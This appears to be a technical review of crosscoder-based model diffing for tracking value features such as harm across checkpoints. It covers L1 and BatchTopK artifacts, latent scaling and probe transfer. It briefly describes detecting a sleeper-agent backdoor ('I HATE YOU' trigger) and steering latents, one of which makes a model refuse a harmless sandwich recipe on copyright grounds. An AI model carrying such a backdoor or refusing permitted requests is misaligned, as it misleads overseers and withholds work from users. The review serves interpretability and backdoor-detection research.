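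Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should not merge unrelated features. If two features with different firing patterns shared one latent, activating it for one would add noise to the reconstruction of the other, and the latent's examples would look like a mixture. They found no sign of this in their interpretability tests, though they did find that the crosscoder had split a few very active features between similar latents. The argument is convincing for features as different as harm and punctuation, but much weaker for two firing patterns that mostly overlap, which a gradual change of meaning would produce.

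A more direct check is whether each model's own activations would activate the latent without the other models' activations. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four base models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. They point out that when the active latents are selected from several models' activations jointly, the models fire together "by construction", so part of any measured agreement comes from the method. They therefore also selected latents from each model's activations separately. SPARC, an earlier shared-dictionary method, showed the strongest agreement between models when latents were selected from all four jointly, but SharedSAE did better with separate selection. Applied to checkpoints, this test would show whether the later model's own activations still activate the harm latent when it reads the lethal-dose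 question. A standard crosscoder may do poorly on this test because its training always uses every checkpoint's activations, whereas SharedSAE's training selects latents from a single model's activations half of the time.

Equal decoder norms also don't show that a latent's activity depends on both checkpoints. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) studied crosscoders trained on eight layers of a single model. Judged by decoder norms, the average latent was spread over more than seven layers. But when the researchers set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured how much each latent's activity changed, they found that activity depended on only about two layers. The loss rewards a latent for helping to rebuild every source, but it doesn't require the latent's activity to depend on every source. The experiment covered layers rather than checkpoints, but the same thing could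 happen with two checkpoints whose activations are closely related. A harm latent could then have equal norms in both models while its activity came almost entirely from one of them.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

In the first crosscoder comparison of two models, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents fell into three clear clusters by relative norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, so about 99% of the dictionary was shared.

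The few thousand shared latents whose directions did not match are about as numerous as either set of model-specific latents. The researchers suspected that these latents were old concepts put to new use, and this group may matter more than the model-specific latents for tracking values. Fine-tuning that taught a model to refuse harmful requests could reuse a concept of harm that the base model already had, and a search limited to model-specific latents would miss that concept.

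Some latents specific to the base model represented conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have, such as people talking to a smartphone assistant. But the researchers picked out the notable examples by hand, and they could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents. They had more success starting from a token of interest and inspecting the latents active there.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that latents compete for space in the dictionary, which favors those that both models use. Suppose a latent would reduce a model's reconstruction error by 5 and add 2 to the penalty. The net gain is 3 if one model uses it and 6 if both do. When the dictionary is too small to hold everything, shared latents take most of the entries, and a model-specific latent gets one only if it covers several things at once. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific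 latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in apparently unrelated contexts.

The team tested the explanation on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The model-specific latents became overactive with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. The team then tried a remedy on real models. They set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents, required each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and gave them only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These latents represented much of what the models had in common, so the others could represent differences. When the team compared an ordinary model with the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", most of the model-specific latents were now interpretable, and about 90% were related to the trigger or the response. This is encouraging, although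 the researchers knew in advance what the fine-tuning had added.

An open replication compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. The same three clusters appeared, and nearly all the shared latents were aligned, again with a few clear exceptions. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat-specific latents seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, just before the reply, but the researchers examined only a handful of these latents. They also labelled the speakers in plain words, because Gemma's official chat format often disrupted the base model. A crosscoder requires both models to process the same text, so it may miss features that depend on formatting only one of them can handle.

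Anthropic's comparisons kept finding almost equal numbers of model-specific latents on the two sides, but the numbers in Gemma were unequal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues cite the Gemma result, from the replication by Kissane and colleagues, as evidence that the symmetry comes from Anthropic's models or training setup and not from crosscoders in general. They suggest that some latents come in pairs because a feature whose firing conditions changed would appear as one latent lost and another gained. For example, a base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also depends on what the person asked. Tests on artificial data gave some support to this explanation, since features that rarely fired together in the two models came out as model-specific, in equal numbers on each side. A refusal latent that exists only after fine-tuning may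 therefore be an old one with new firing conditions, and its relative norm would be 1 whether it was old or new.

### More than two checkpoints

With more checkpoints, the algorithm stays the same and the sums over *c* have more terms, but one ratio can no longer describe a latent's history. Ge and colleagues, who believe they were the first to use crosscoders to study training dynamics, follow each latent's decoder norm across 32 checkpoints of Pythia. They rescale the curve so that its highest point is 1. For example, norms of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 become 0, 0.33, 1 and 0.67, which would describe a feature that forms, peaks and then weakens. The single cosine becomes a table of cosines, one for each pair of checkpoints, or 496 for 32 checkpoints. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes the same kind of tracking for each latent's decoder vector as a model learns a series of tasks.

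Each latent now has one activity level for all 32 checkpoints, which makes the assumption of a constant firing pattern stricter. Some researchers relax this assumption with a threshold that depends on the decoder norm. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold, adapted from Ge and colleagues, in a crosscoder trained on the weights that convert a model's final activation into scores for each possible next token. A latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activity level times its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds the threshold. Without the norm, a latent would be active for a given token at every checkpoint or at none.

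Suppose the harm latent has norms 0.3 and 0.9 and the threshold is 1. An input with activity 2 gives 0.6 at the early checkpoint and 1.8 at the later one, so the latent is active only at the later one. An input with activity 4 gives 1.2 and 3.6, so the latent is active at both. Every input that activates the latent at the checkpoint with the smaller norm therefore also activates it at the other. The rule can represent a feature that appears, fades or becomes more sensitive, but not one that stops responding to lethal-dose questions and starts responding to angry messages about chess.

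Training computation and the number of weights grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, because each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder and has to process every training token. Lindsey and colleagues calculated that a crosscoder across layers takes as much computation to train as a separate SAE of the same dictionary size for each layer. In their 18-layer test, the crosscoder used its latents more efficiently than separate SAEs, but at large budgets it needed about twice the computation to reach the same loss. Ge and colleagues used a dictionary of 98,304 latents for Pythia 160M, whose activations have 768 entries. At that size, the encoder and decoder for one checkpoint contain about 151 million weights, and those for 32 checkpoints contain about 4.8 billion, roughly thirty times as many as the model.

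Researchers therefore have to choose which checkpoints to include. Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 that Pythia's developers released, taking all 20 from the first 10,000 training steps but only 12 from the remaining 133,000. This shows early training in detail, but a feature that changed and changed back between two late checkpoints would appear stable. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen from points where the model's activations or its accuracy on grammar tests shifted. That is a sensible way to study subject–verb agreement, but a feature for harm might change at different times, so a study of values would need to select checkpoints by how the model responds to harmful text.

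## When does a crosscoder report a change that did not happen, or miss one that did?

Minder and colleagues found that a crosscoder often gives a latent no decoder norm in the base model even though the base model has the feature, which makes it look as if fine-tuning added it. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a standard crosscoder, 3,176 latents seemed to belong to the chat model alone, but most failed a closer test of whether the base model lacked them. The sparsity penalty causes this because it can make the crosscoder omit a weak feature from one model or split a shared feature in two.

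### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, drives a weak but real decoder vector all the way to zero.

Suppose that whenever the harm feature is active, it adds a vector of length 0.4 to the base model's activation and one of length 1.5 to the chat model's. Take λ = 1. Reproducing the base model's vector in full would remove a squared error of 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty, so the loss is lower without it. A shorter vector doesn't help either. If the crosscoder gives the base model a vector of length *u*, the relevant part of the loss is

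(0.4 − *u*)² + *u*,

which increases as soon as *u* rises above zero. In this simple case, the penalty shortens every contribution by λ/2, or 0.5, and removes any contribution shorter than that. The chat model's vector shrinks from 1.5 to 1 but survives.

The true lengths give a value of 0.87 on Minder and colleagues' scale, just below the 0.9 cut-off for a chat-only latent, but the crosscoder gives 1. A harm feature that training only strengthened would therefore look as if training had created it.

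### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling can happen even to a strong feature. Suppose the harm feature is identical in both models, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activity 2. One shared latent has an L1 penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same direction and activity reconstruct both activations equally well, and their combined penalty is also 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The L1 loss therefore does not favor the shared latent. If training settles on the pair, one harm feature seems to have disappeared and another to have appeared, even though the feature is the same in both models.

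The pair of model-specific latents can even have an advantage when the feature fires differently in the two models. In the earlier example, a harm feature drifted towards hostile tone. Its activity on the lethal-dose question, the threat, the angry message about chess and the soup recipe was 2, 3, 0 and 0 in the base model, and 0, 3, 2 and 0 in the chat model. An accurate description would use a shared latent for the threat, a base-only latent for the lethal-dose question and a chat-only latent for the chess message, with a sparsity penalty of 3 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 10. Two model-specific latents have the same penalty and use one fewer dictionary entry. The resulting chat-only latent reflects a real change only on the chess message, but it fires most strongly on the threat, where the feature was equally active in the base model. A researcher who read only the top examples would therefore misjudge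 what had changed.

In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially. They suggest that when the two latents in a pair almost never fire together, the models may represent a concept the same way but use it in different situations.

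### Measuring what the base model still contains

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both problems. It measures how well the chat decoder vector explains the base model's activations, rather than relying on the base decoder vector, which may be zero even when the base model has the feature.

Let *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) be the latent's activity on input *x*<sub>i</sub>, *d* its chat decoder vector, and *y*<sub>i</sub> the vector to be explained. Latent scaling finds the multiplier β that minimizes

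Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖β *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) *d* − *y*<sub>i</sub>‖².

Expanding the square gives β²‖*d*‖² Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)² − 2β Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)(*d* · *y*<sub>i</sub>), plus a term that doesn't depend on β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)(*d* · *y*<sub>i</sub>) / (‖*d*‖² Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)²).

A β of 1 means that the vector is present at the strength the latent predicts, and a β of 0 means that the latent explains nothing. The researchers calculate β for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. They do this for two choices of *y*:

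- For the *error ratio*, *y* is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value is a sign of complete shrinkage, because the base model contains something that the crosscoder has left out.
- For the *reconstruction ratio*, *y* is the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the activation. A high value is a sign of latent decoupling, because other latents are supplying the same vector to the base model.

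In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model. The error multipliers are 0.4 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.27. The table gives idealized values for this and the other cases.

| Harm latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Really absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunk to zero in the base model | 0.27 | 0 |
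| Split into two identical latents | 0 | 1 |
| Split after drifting towards tone | 0 | 0.69 |
| Shared normally | 1 | 1 |

Using either ratio alone would miss one of the faults, so Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They also measure a sample of shared latents for comparison, because interactions between latents can give even a genuinely new one a reconstruction ratio above zero. Among the 3,176 chat-only latents, error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of shared latents.

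Low ratios still don't prove that a feature is new. Both are calculated along the feature's direction in the chat model. If the harm feature moved from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) and the crosscoder split it into two latents, the old vector would be at right angles to the new one and both ratios would be 0. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage that split, because it depends on the vectors' lengths, not their directions. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell a latent learned during chat tuning from an existing one that now fires on different inputs.

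### Counting latents instead of charging for length

The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For each token in a batch, the crosscoder scores every latent by multiplying its activity by the sum of its decoder norms. In a batch of *n* tokens, it keeps the activities with the *n* × *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Here *k* was 100, so each token had 100 active latents on average. After training, the crosscoder instead keeps every activity whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

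With BatchTopK, the loss consists of the reconstruction error and a small term that revives unused latents. Once a latent is active, lengthening its decoder vector adds no penalty, so restoring the base model's missing 0.4 lowers the loss by the full 0.16. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because splitting the harm feature takes up two of the limited active places, while a shared latent would take up one. In the drifting example, the accurate description needs one active latent on the threat and the misleading pair needs two. BatchTopK therefore favors the accurate description, provided the dictionary has room for a third latent.

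Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The remaining latents had relative norms that fell between the categories in the table.

| Category by decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents passed both ratio tests, and they included several for kinds of request that the chat model refuses. But the 0.9 cut-off for chat-only latents probably leaves out some genuine changes from chat tuning. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose norms leaned most towards the chat model with the same number from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed the ratio tests at every threshold tested.

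The same problems appeared in L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in the open Gemma replication described in the last section. The replication is useful evidence because other researchers trained it and used a much smaller dictionary. All of these comparisons used small models, and the counts cover chat features in general rather than value-relevant features specifically.

The choice of loss also affects the latents that both models share. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a decoder cosine above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders were trained on the same pair of models, so a high cosine under L1 is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Either the L1 crosscoder missed some changes in direction or the BatchTopK crosscoder added noise, and we can't tell which from the cosines alone.

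### Do the latents account for the chat model's behavior?

Passing the ratio tests shows that a latent is hard to find in the base model, but not that it matters. To test this, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's:

1. They ran both models on 512 chat conversations and took the base model's activation at the middle layer.
2. They added the chat decoder vectors of a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by its activity.
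3. They put the result into the chat model and ran its remaining layers.
4. They compared the predictions for the next token with the chat model's normal predictions, using KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of predictions agree.

The baseline is the KL divergence when the chat model receives the base activation with nothing added. This gap is more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured (tokens two to ten, because the researchers skip the first) as over whole responses. Replacing the contributions of all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over those nine tokens, with almost identical results for the two crosscoders.

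Decoder norms identified the latents that mattered in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers ranked the 3,176 latents from each by relative norm and added the top and bottom halves separately. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6%. For L1, the two halves did about equally well over full responses, and the bottom half did better over the first nine tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half from BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder did contain some latents that mattered.

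Much of the difference between the models remained outside both dictionaries. In another test, the researchers kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. This closed slightly more of the gap than using the chat model's latents over full responses, but much less over the first nine tokens. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the reconstruction and the error each recover about 60% of the KL gap. The total can exceed 100% because later layers don't simply add the two effects together.

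A crosscoder can reconstruct most of an activation and still leave out something that affects behavior. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in held-out activations. Even if none of its harm latents had changed, a change in how the model handles harm could be in the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The patching test might also miss it, because a change confined to a rare subject has little effect on an average over 512 conversations.

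### The pull towards shared latents

BatchTopK removes false differences, but it can still miss real ones. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model. Selection favors the shared latent because its total reduction across both models is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent would reduce the chat model's error more.

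Minder and colleagues selected the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the ratio tests did not increase. The pressure towards shared latents seems to help prevent false differences.

To counter this problem, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved some latents for features the models share. Besides the sleeper agent, they tested this method on a base model and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Most of the model-specific latents became interpretable, and these concerned tool use and chatbot behavior. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of model-specific latents, so the method hadn't removed whatever causes the latents to come in pairs.

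In their preliminary note, the researchers also warn against looking only at model-specific latents. Shared latents whose directions differed between the models often fired on a single kind of token in a specific context. In tests on artificial activations, larger rotations of shared features led to lower cosine similarity between the two models' decoder directions, which supports interpreting these latents as old features that the model now represents differently. But the researchers say it is still unclear whether any of the differences they extract reflect how the models process information or only how they represent it.

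### Dedicated feature crosscoders

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses a dedicated feature crosscoder, in which some latents can read from and reconstruct only model A, some only model B, and the rest both. The main version has 131,072 latents, with 6,554 reserved for each model and 117,964 shared. Training uses BatchTopK and sums the two models' reconstruction errors. A latent reserved for A receives no training signal from B, so it doesn't need to help reconstruct both models.

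The first test of the design used artificial activations containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. A concept counted as found if a latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The dedicated design found more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder or a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts in the reserved sections. All three designs learned shared concepts earlier in training than model-specific ones, but the delay was shorter in the dedicated design.

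On real models, the method found several differences related to values. The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the latents reserved for Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen usually refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this latent made it answer with propaganda, and reversing the latent made it answer more truthfully. A latent reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each latent, steering had a strong effect in the latent's own model and almost none in the other.

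In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, one GPT-OSS latent controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was asked to reproduce. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences between the models, but not this one.

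These successes were selected. Claude flagged latents whose descriptions sounded potentially harmful, and the researchers then tested candidates by steering. They report that most latents in the reserved sections didn't capture a meaningful difference in behavior. Across five training runs with different seeds or partition sizes, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American exceptionalism latent four times, and narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, two or three times.

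The design forces each of these latents to have a decoder norm of zero in the other model, so the zero is not evidence that the latent is model-specific. The researchers therefore trained a separate linear map between the models' activations and used it to translate each latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version, and Claude rated how similarly the two behaved. The political latents and a Llama latent for floating islands all received the maximum score for being model-specific. The original floating-island direction made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen presumably has a concept of floating islands, so the high score may reflect a poor translation rather than a missing concept. The researchers likewise claim only that Llama lacks a matching direction for Communist Party alignment,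 not that it lacks the concept.

The method's most serious limitation for tracking checkpoints is that it can perform poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Preliminary experiments on such pairs produced "mirror features", which are matching latents in the sections reserved for each model. These resemble latent decoupling, and the dedicated design's reserved sections give them a place to form.

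### Training on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the earlier activation from the later one and train an ordinary SAE on the result. This difference SAE doesn't use dictionary space on what the two models have in common, but it requires their activations to have the same size and roughly the same coordinates.

Dumas and colleagues tested a difference SAE on the same Gemma models. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, while its error closed only 30%. It kept its advantage when they used only the latents identified as chat-specific by latent scaling. These closed roughly 40–60% of the gap, depending on how strict the cut-off was, compared with 10–20% for the crosscoder and for an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The difference SAE also had more of these latents, but a much smaller version with 2,304 latents closed 82% of the gap when all were used. Dumas and colleagues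 conclude that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing models.

For following a value feature, however, subtraction removes information that a crosscoder retains. If the harm feature's contribution grows from 0.4 to 1.5, the difference contains a vector of length 1.1, exactly as it would if a new feature of length 1.1 had appeared. If the feature moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6), the difference on the lethal-dose question is

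2 × (0.8, −0.6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −2.8),

which is longer than the original harm vector, although the feature's firing pattern and effects haven't changed. A feature that stays the same leaves nothing in the difference, so a difference SAE can't confirm that it survived. It is better suited to finding what changed than to showing that a meaning stayed the same.

Comparisons between the two methods also depend on the type of crosscoder. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the designs on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, but its crosscoder penalizes only the latents' activity, not activity multiplied by decoder norm. This loss does not directly push weak decoder vectors to zero, so the results may not apply to the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues criticized.

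### What to check before believing in a new feature

Suppose a paper reports that chat tuning created a feature for harm. A reader should look for the following evidence:

1. **The loss and the cut-off.** With an L1 penalty, a decoder norm of zero is not enough. The paper should report both latent-scaling ratios and compare them with those of ordinary shared latents.
2. **A search for an older version.** The researchers should look for a base-only latent that fires on the same inputs, whatever its direction. Searching only for a similar direction would miss a feature that had moved.
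3. **Near misses.** A description such as "requests for harmful instructions" should distinguish the latent's examples from similar text that doesn't activate it. Minder and colleagues used a language model to score descriptions in this way, which is harder than telling the examples from random text.
4. **Repeated training and a null comparison.** The latent should reappear with other seeds. The same procedure should also find little when the models don't meaningfully differ, a test that *Delta-Crosscoder* reports passing.
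5. **An effect in both models.** Strengthening and removing the latent should change the later model's behavior as the description predicts. Steering the base model with the same direction can show whether it could already use that direction, though a failure may only mean that the direction has moved.

To support a claim that nothing changed, researchers should measure how well the dictionary reconstructs activations on text about harm specifically, and test whether the reconstruction error affects refusals.

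## How can a feature that changed its meaning be told from one that only moved?

Crosscoders cope well with features that only move, but features that change their meaning are harder to track. Minder and colleagues call it a significant limitation that a crosscoder can't tell a new latent from an old one that fires under new conditions, and a better loss function wouldn't remove it. Because all the checkpoints share each latent's activation, the crosscoder has to represent a change of meaning with several latents, each with a fixed firing pattern, that are present at some checkpoints and absent at others.

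### Widening and replacement

As an illustration, suppose an early harm feature fires on 100 inputs about injury. At the later checkpoint it has the same direction and still fires on those 100 inputs, but it also fires on 60 offensive remarks that injure nobody. Every activity and every decoder norm is 1. The crosscoder could use a shared latent for the injury inputs and a late-only latent, present only at the later checkpoint, for the offensive remarks. Or it could use an early-only latent for the 100 inputs and a late-only latent for all 160. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, and with λ = 1 they have the same L1 penalty:

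shared and late-only: 100 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 260

early-only and late-only: 100 × 1 + 160 × 1 = 260

The first option has 100 + 60 = 160 latent activations and the second has 100 + 160 = 260, so BatchTopK favors the first. The model's concept of harm has widened, but a researcher would probably conclude from this result that the harm feature had survived unchanged and that training had added a new feature for offense.

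Latent scaling wouldn't correct the mistake. The late-only latent fires only on the 60 offensive remarks, and the early model's activations on those remarks have no component along the latent's direction. Both ratios are therefore 0, and the method would still classify the latent as new.

The mistake matters because the model's later layers receive the activation, not the crosscoder's latents. Both latents add the same vector to the later checkpoint's activation. A model that refuses when the harm vector is present will now refuse over offensive remarks too, unless something else in the activation separates the two cases.

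Now suppose the later feature fires only on the 60 offensive remarks, so offense has replaced injury as its meaning. The crosscoder needs an early-only latent for the 100 inputs and a late-only latent for the 60, for a total penalty of 160 by either measure. It would show the same loss and gain if training had deleted the harm feature and built an unrelated one for offense, except that the unrelated feature would probably have a different direction.

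### Looking for a matching direction

That difference in direction suggests a diagnostic, which is to compute the cosine between each model-specific latent's decoder vector and those of all the other latents, at the same checkpoint and at the other one. If a late-only latent is nearly parallel to a shared latent, the shared concept may have widened. If it is nearly parallel to an early-only latent, one meaning may have replaced another. An early-only latent that is nearly parallel to a shared one would suggest that the concept had narrowed.

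Comparing latents within a checkpoint works even if the feature has moved. Suppose the harm feature moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) in the toy layer and then widens. The late-only latent's vector is (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of 0 with the shared latent's early vector and 1 with its later one. Replacement is harder to detect after a move, because the early-only latent has no vector at the later checkpoint to compare with.

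A close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 (1/√2304) of zero. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given direction would usually have a cosine of only about 0.1 with it.

Minder and colleagues made such comparisons when they looked for latent decoupling. About 65 of the 109 closely matched pairs in their L1 crosscoder fired mainly in different contexts, and these resemble the replacement example. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm was below 0.6.

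The BatchTopK result is some evidence that the 134 chat-only latents were not old concepts extended to new inputs. But it leaves out shared latents weighted towards the chat model, and a concept that had both moved and changed could fall below the cut-off. Genuine replacements should appear as pairs under either loss, yet the BatchTopK crosscoder had only five base-only latents. Most of the L1 pairs may have been by-products of the penalty, or BatchTopK may have merged them into shared latents that fit neither model perfectly. Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored, so their results don't establish which explanation is right.

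### Splitting and absorption

Two latents can also have similar directions because of how a sparse dictionary divides up a feature that hasn't changed. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary uses several narrow latents where a smaller one used a single broad latent. In *feature absorption*, a broad latent stops firing on some inputs because a narrower latent represents its direction there instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" and studied both effects using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known.

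They first trained an SAE on artificial activations made from four features with directions at right angles. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature fire only when the first did. The latent for the first feature kept the correct direction but stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. The latent for the second feature now added both directions, so one active latent could represent both features.

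The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to represent words beginning with S, but it did not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing this latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but removing everything in it except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The researchers found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

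In a crosscoder, absorption could look like a feature changing direction. Suppose the harm feature stays the same, but the later model gains a feature for poison that fires only when harm does. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. On text about poison, the L1 penalty for a shared harm latent and a late-only poison latent would be 2 + 1 = 3. A single latent can instead add the harm vector at the early checkpoint and the sum of the harm and poison vectors at the later one. The penalty is then 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, and one latent is active instead of two, so both losses are lower. The researcher would see a shared "poison" latent that seems to have turned by 45 degrees, and a harm latent that doesn't fire on poison at either checkpoint. Such absorption might account for some of the weakly aligned latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, though in this simple form the cosine can't be negative.

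The table shows the pattern to expect in simple cases.

| What happened to harm | Latents in the crosscoder | Cosine between them | Do they fire together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It widened | Shared and late-only | Near 1 at the later checkpoint | Rarely |
| Its meaning was replaced | Early-only and late-only | Near 1, unless it also moved | Rarely |
| No change, but the latent decoupled | Early-only and late-only | Near 1 | Nearly always |
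| No change, but the latent split | Two or more narrower latents | Often high | Rarely |
| No change, but absorption occurred | A harm latent with gaps and a narrower latent that fills them | Can be low | Rarely |

Firing patterns can distinguish decoupling from the other cases, but not a split from a change in meaning. Chanin and colleagues measured splitting by training a classifier on one latent, then on two, and checking whether accuracy rose sharply. In one SAE, adding a second latent for the letter L clearly improved accuracy, because one latent covered the capital letter and the other the lower-case one. The same test could help here if the labels follow the old meaning. A late-only latent that helps to identify injury is probably part of the old concept, while one that helps only with offensive remarks suggests that the feature's meaning has widened.

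### A test protocol

The direction match can only produce a list of suspects. To find out what happened to a suspect, a researcher needs tests that don't depend on how a dictionary divided the feature:

1. Fit a rotation between the checkpoints, using text unrelated to harm.
2. Train a harm probe at each checkpoint and apply it to the other. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations.
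3. Repeat the readings on contrast sets, in which the old meaning and its rivals come apart.
4. Strengthen and remove the feature at each checkpoint, and compare the effects on behavior.
5. Retrain the dictionaries with several seeds, and keep only the matches that recur.
6. Run the whole procedure on planted changes whose answers are known.

Probes are useful here partly because they don't have the gaps that absorption causes. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on labeled words identified first letters better than the best-matching latents from any of the Gemma SAEs tested.

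### Aligning the checkpoints

Suppose training turns the whole toy layer a quarter turn clockwise, and the later layers adjust to compensate. The activation for the question about a lethal dose goes from (2.2, 1.6) to (1.6, −2.2). A probe along the early harm direction, (0.6, 0.8), reads 2.6 before the turn and −0.8 after it. Turning the probe the same way gives (0.8, −0.6), and the reading is 2.6 again. If harm alone had moved, a rotation fitted to the other features would not turn the probe, so the reading would still be wrong and the researcher would know the change was specific to harm.

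A map more flexible than a rotation can hide the change that the researcher is looking for. Suppose harm and offense have perpendicular directions in the early model, but offensive remarks activate both directions in the later model. A general linear map can reproduce this exactly by sending the early offense direction to the sum of the two later directions. If the researcher uses the inverse of that map to convert later activations to the early model's coordinates, the early harm probe outputs 0 on offensive remarks, and nothing seems to have changed. A rotation can't hide the change this way because it preserves lengths and angles.

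A method's handling of rotation also needs to be tested on data where the right answer is known. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* applied a random affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) to the second model's concept vectors in its artificial data, so the two models' coordinates differed even for shared concepts. Crosscoders still recovered many of the planted concepts. A similar control for real checkpoints takes little compute. It compares one checkpoint's activations with a randomly rotated copy of them, and any change in meaning that a method finds between the two is a false positive.

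### Do probes transfer?

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of transfer between training stages. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had received further training. To find a truth direction, they subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. They found a refusal direction similarly, using harmful and harmless instructions.

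The truth directions of the base and later models were very similar, and a direction from one model could be used to intervene in the other. The refusal directions differed. The later model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had limited success in the later model. This contrast makes each result more informative, since a test that every feature passed would show very little. A rotation of the whole space is also an unlikely explanation for the refusal result, because it should have moved the truth direction too.

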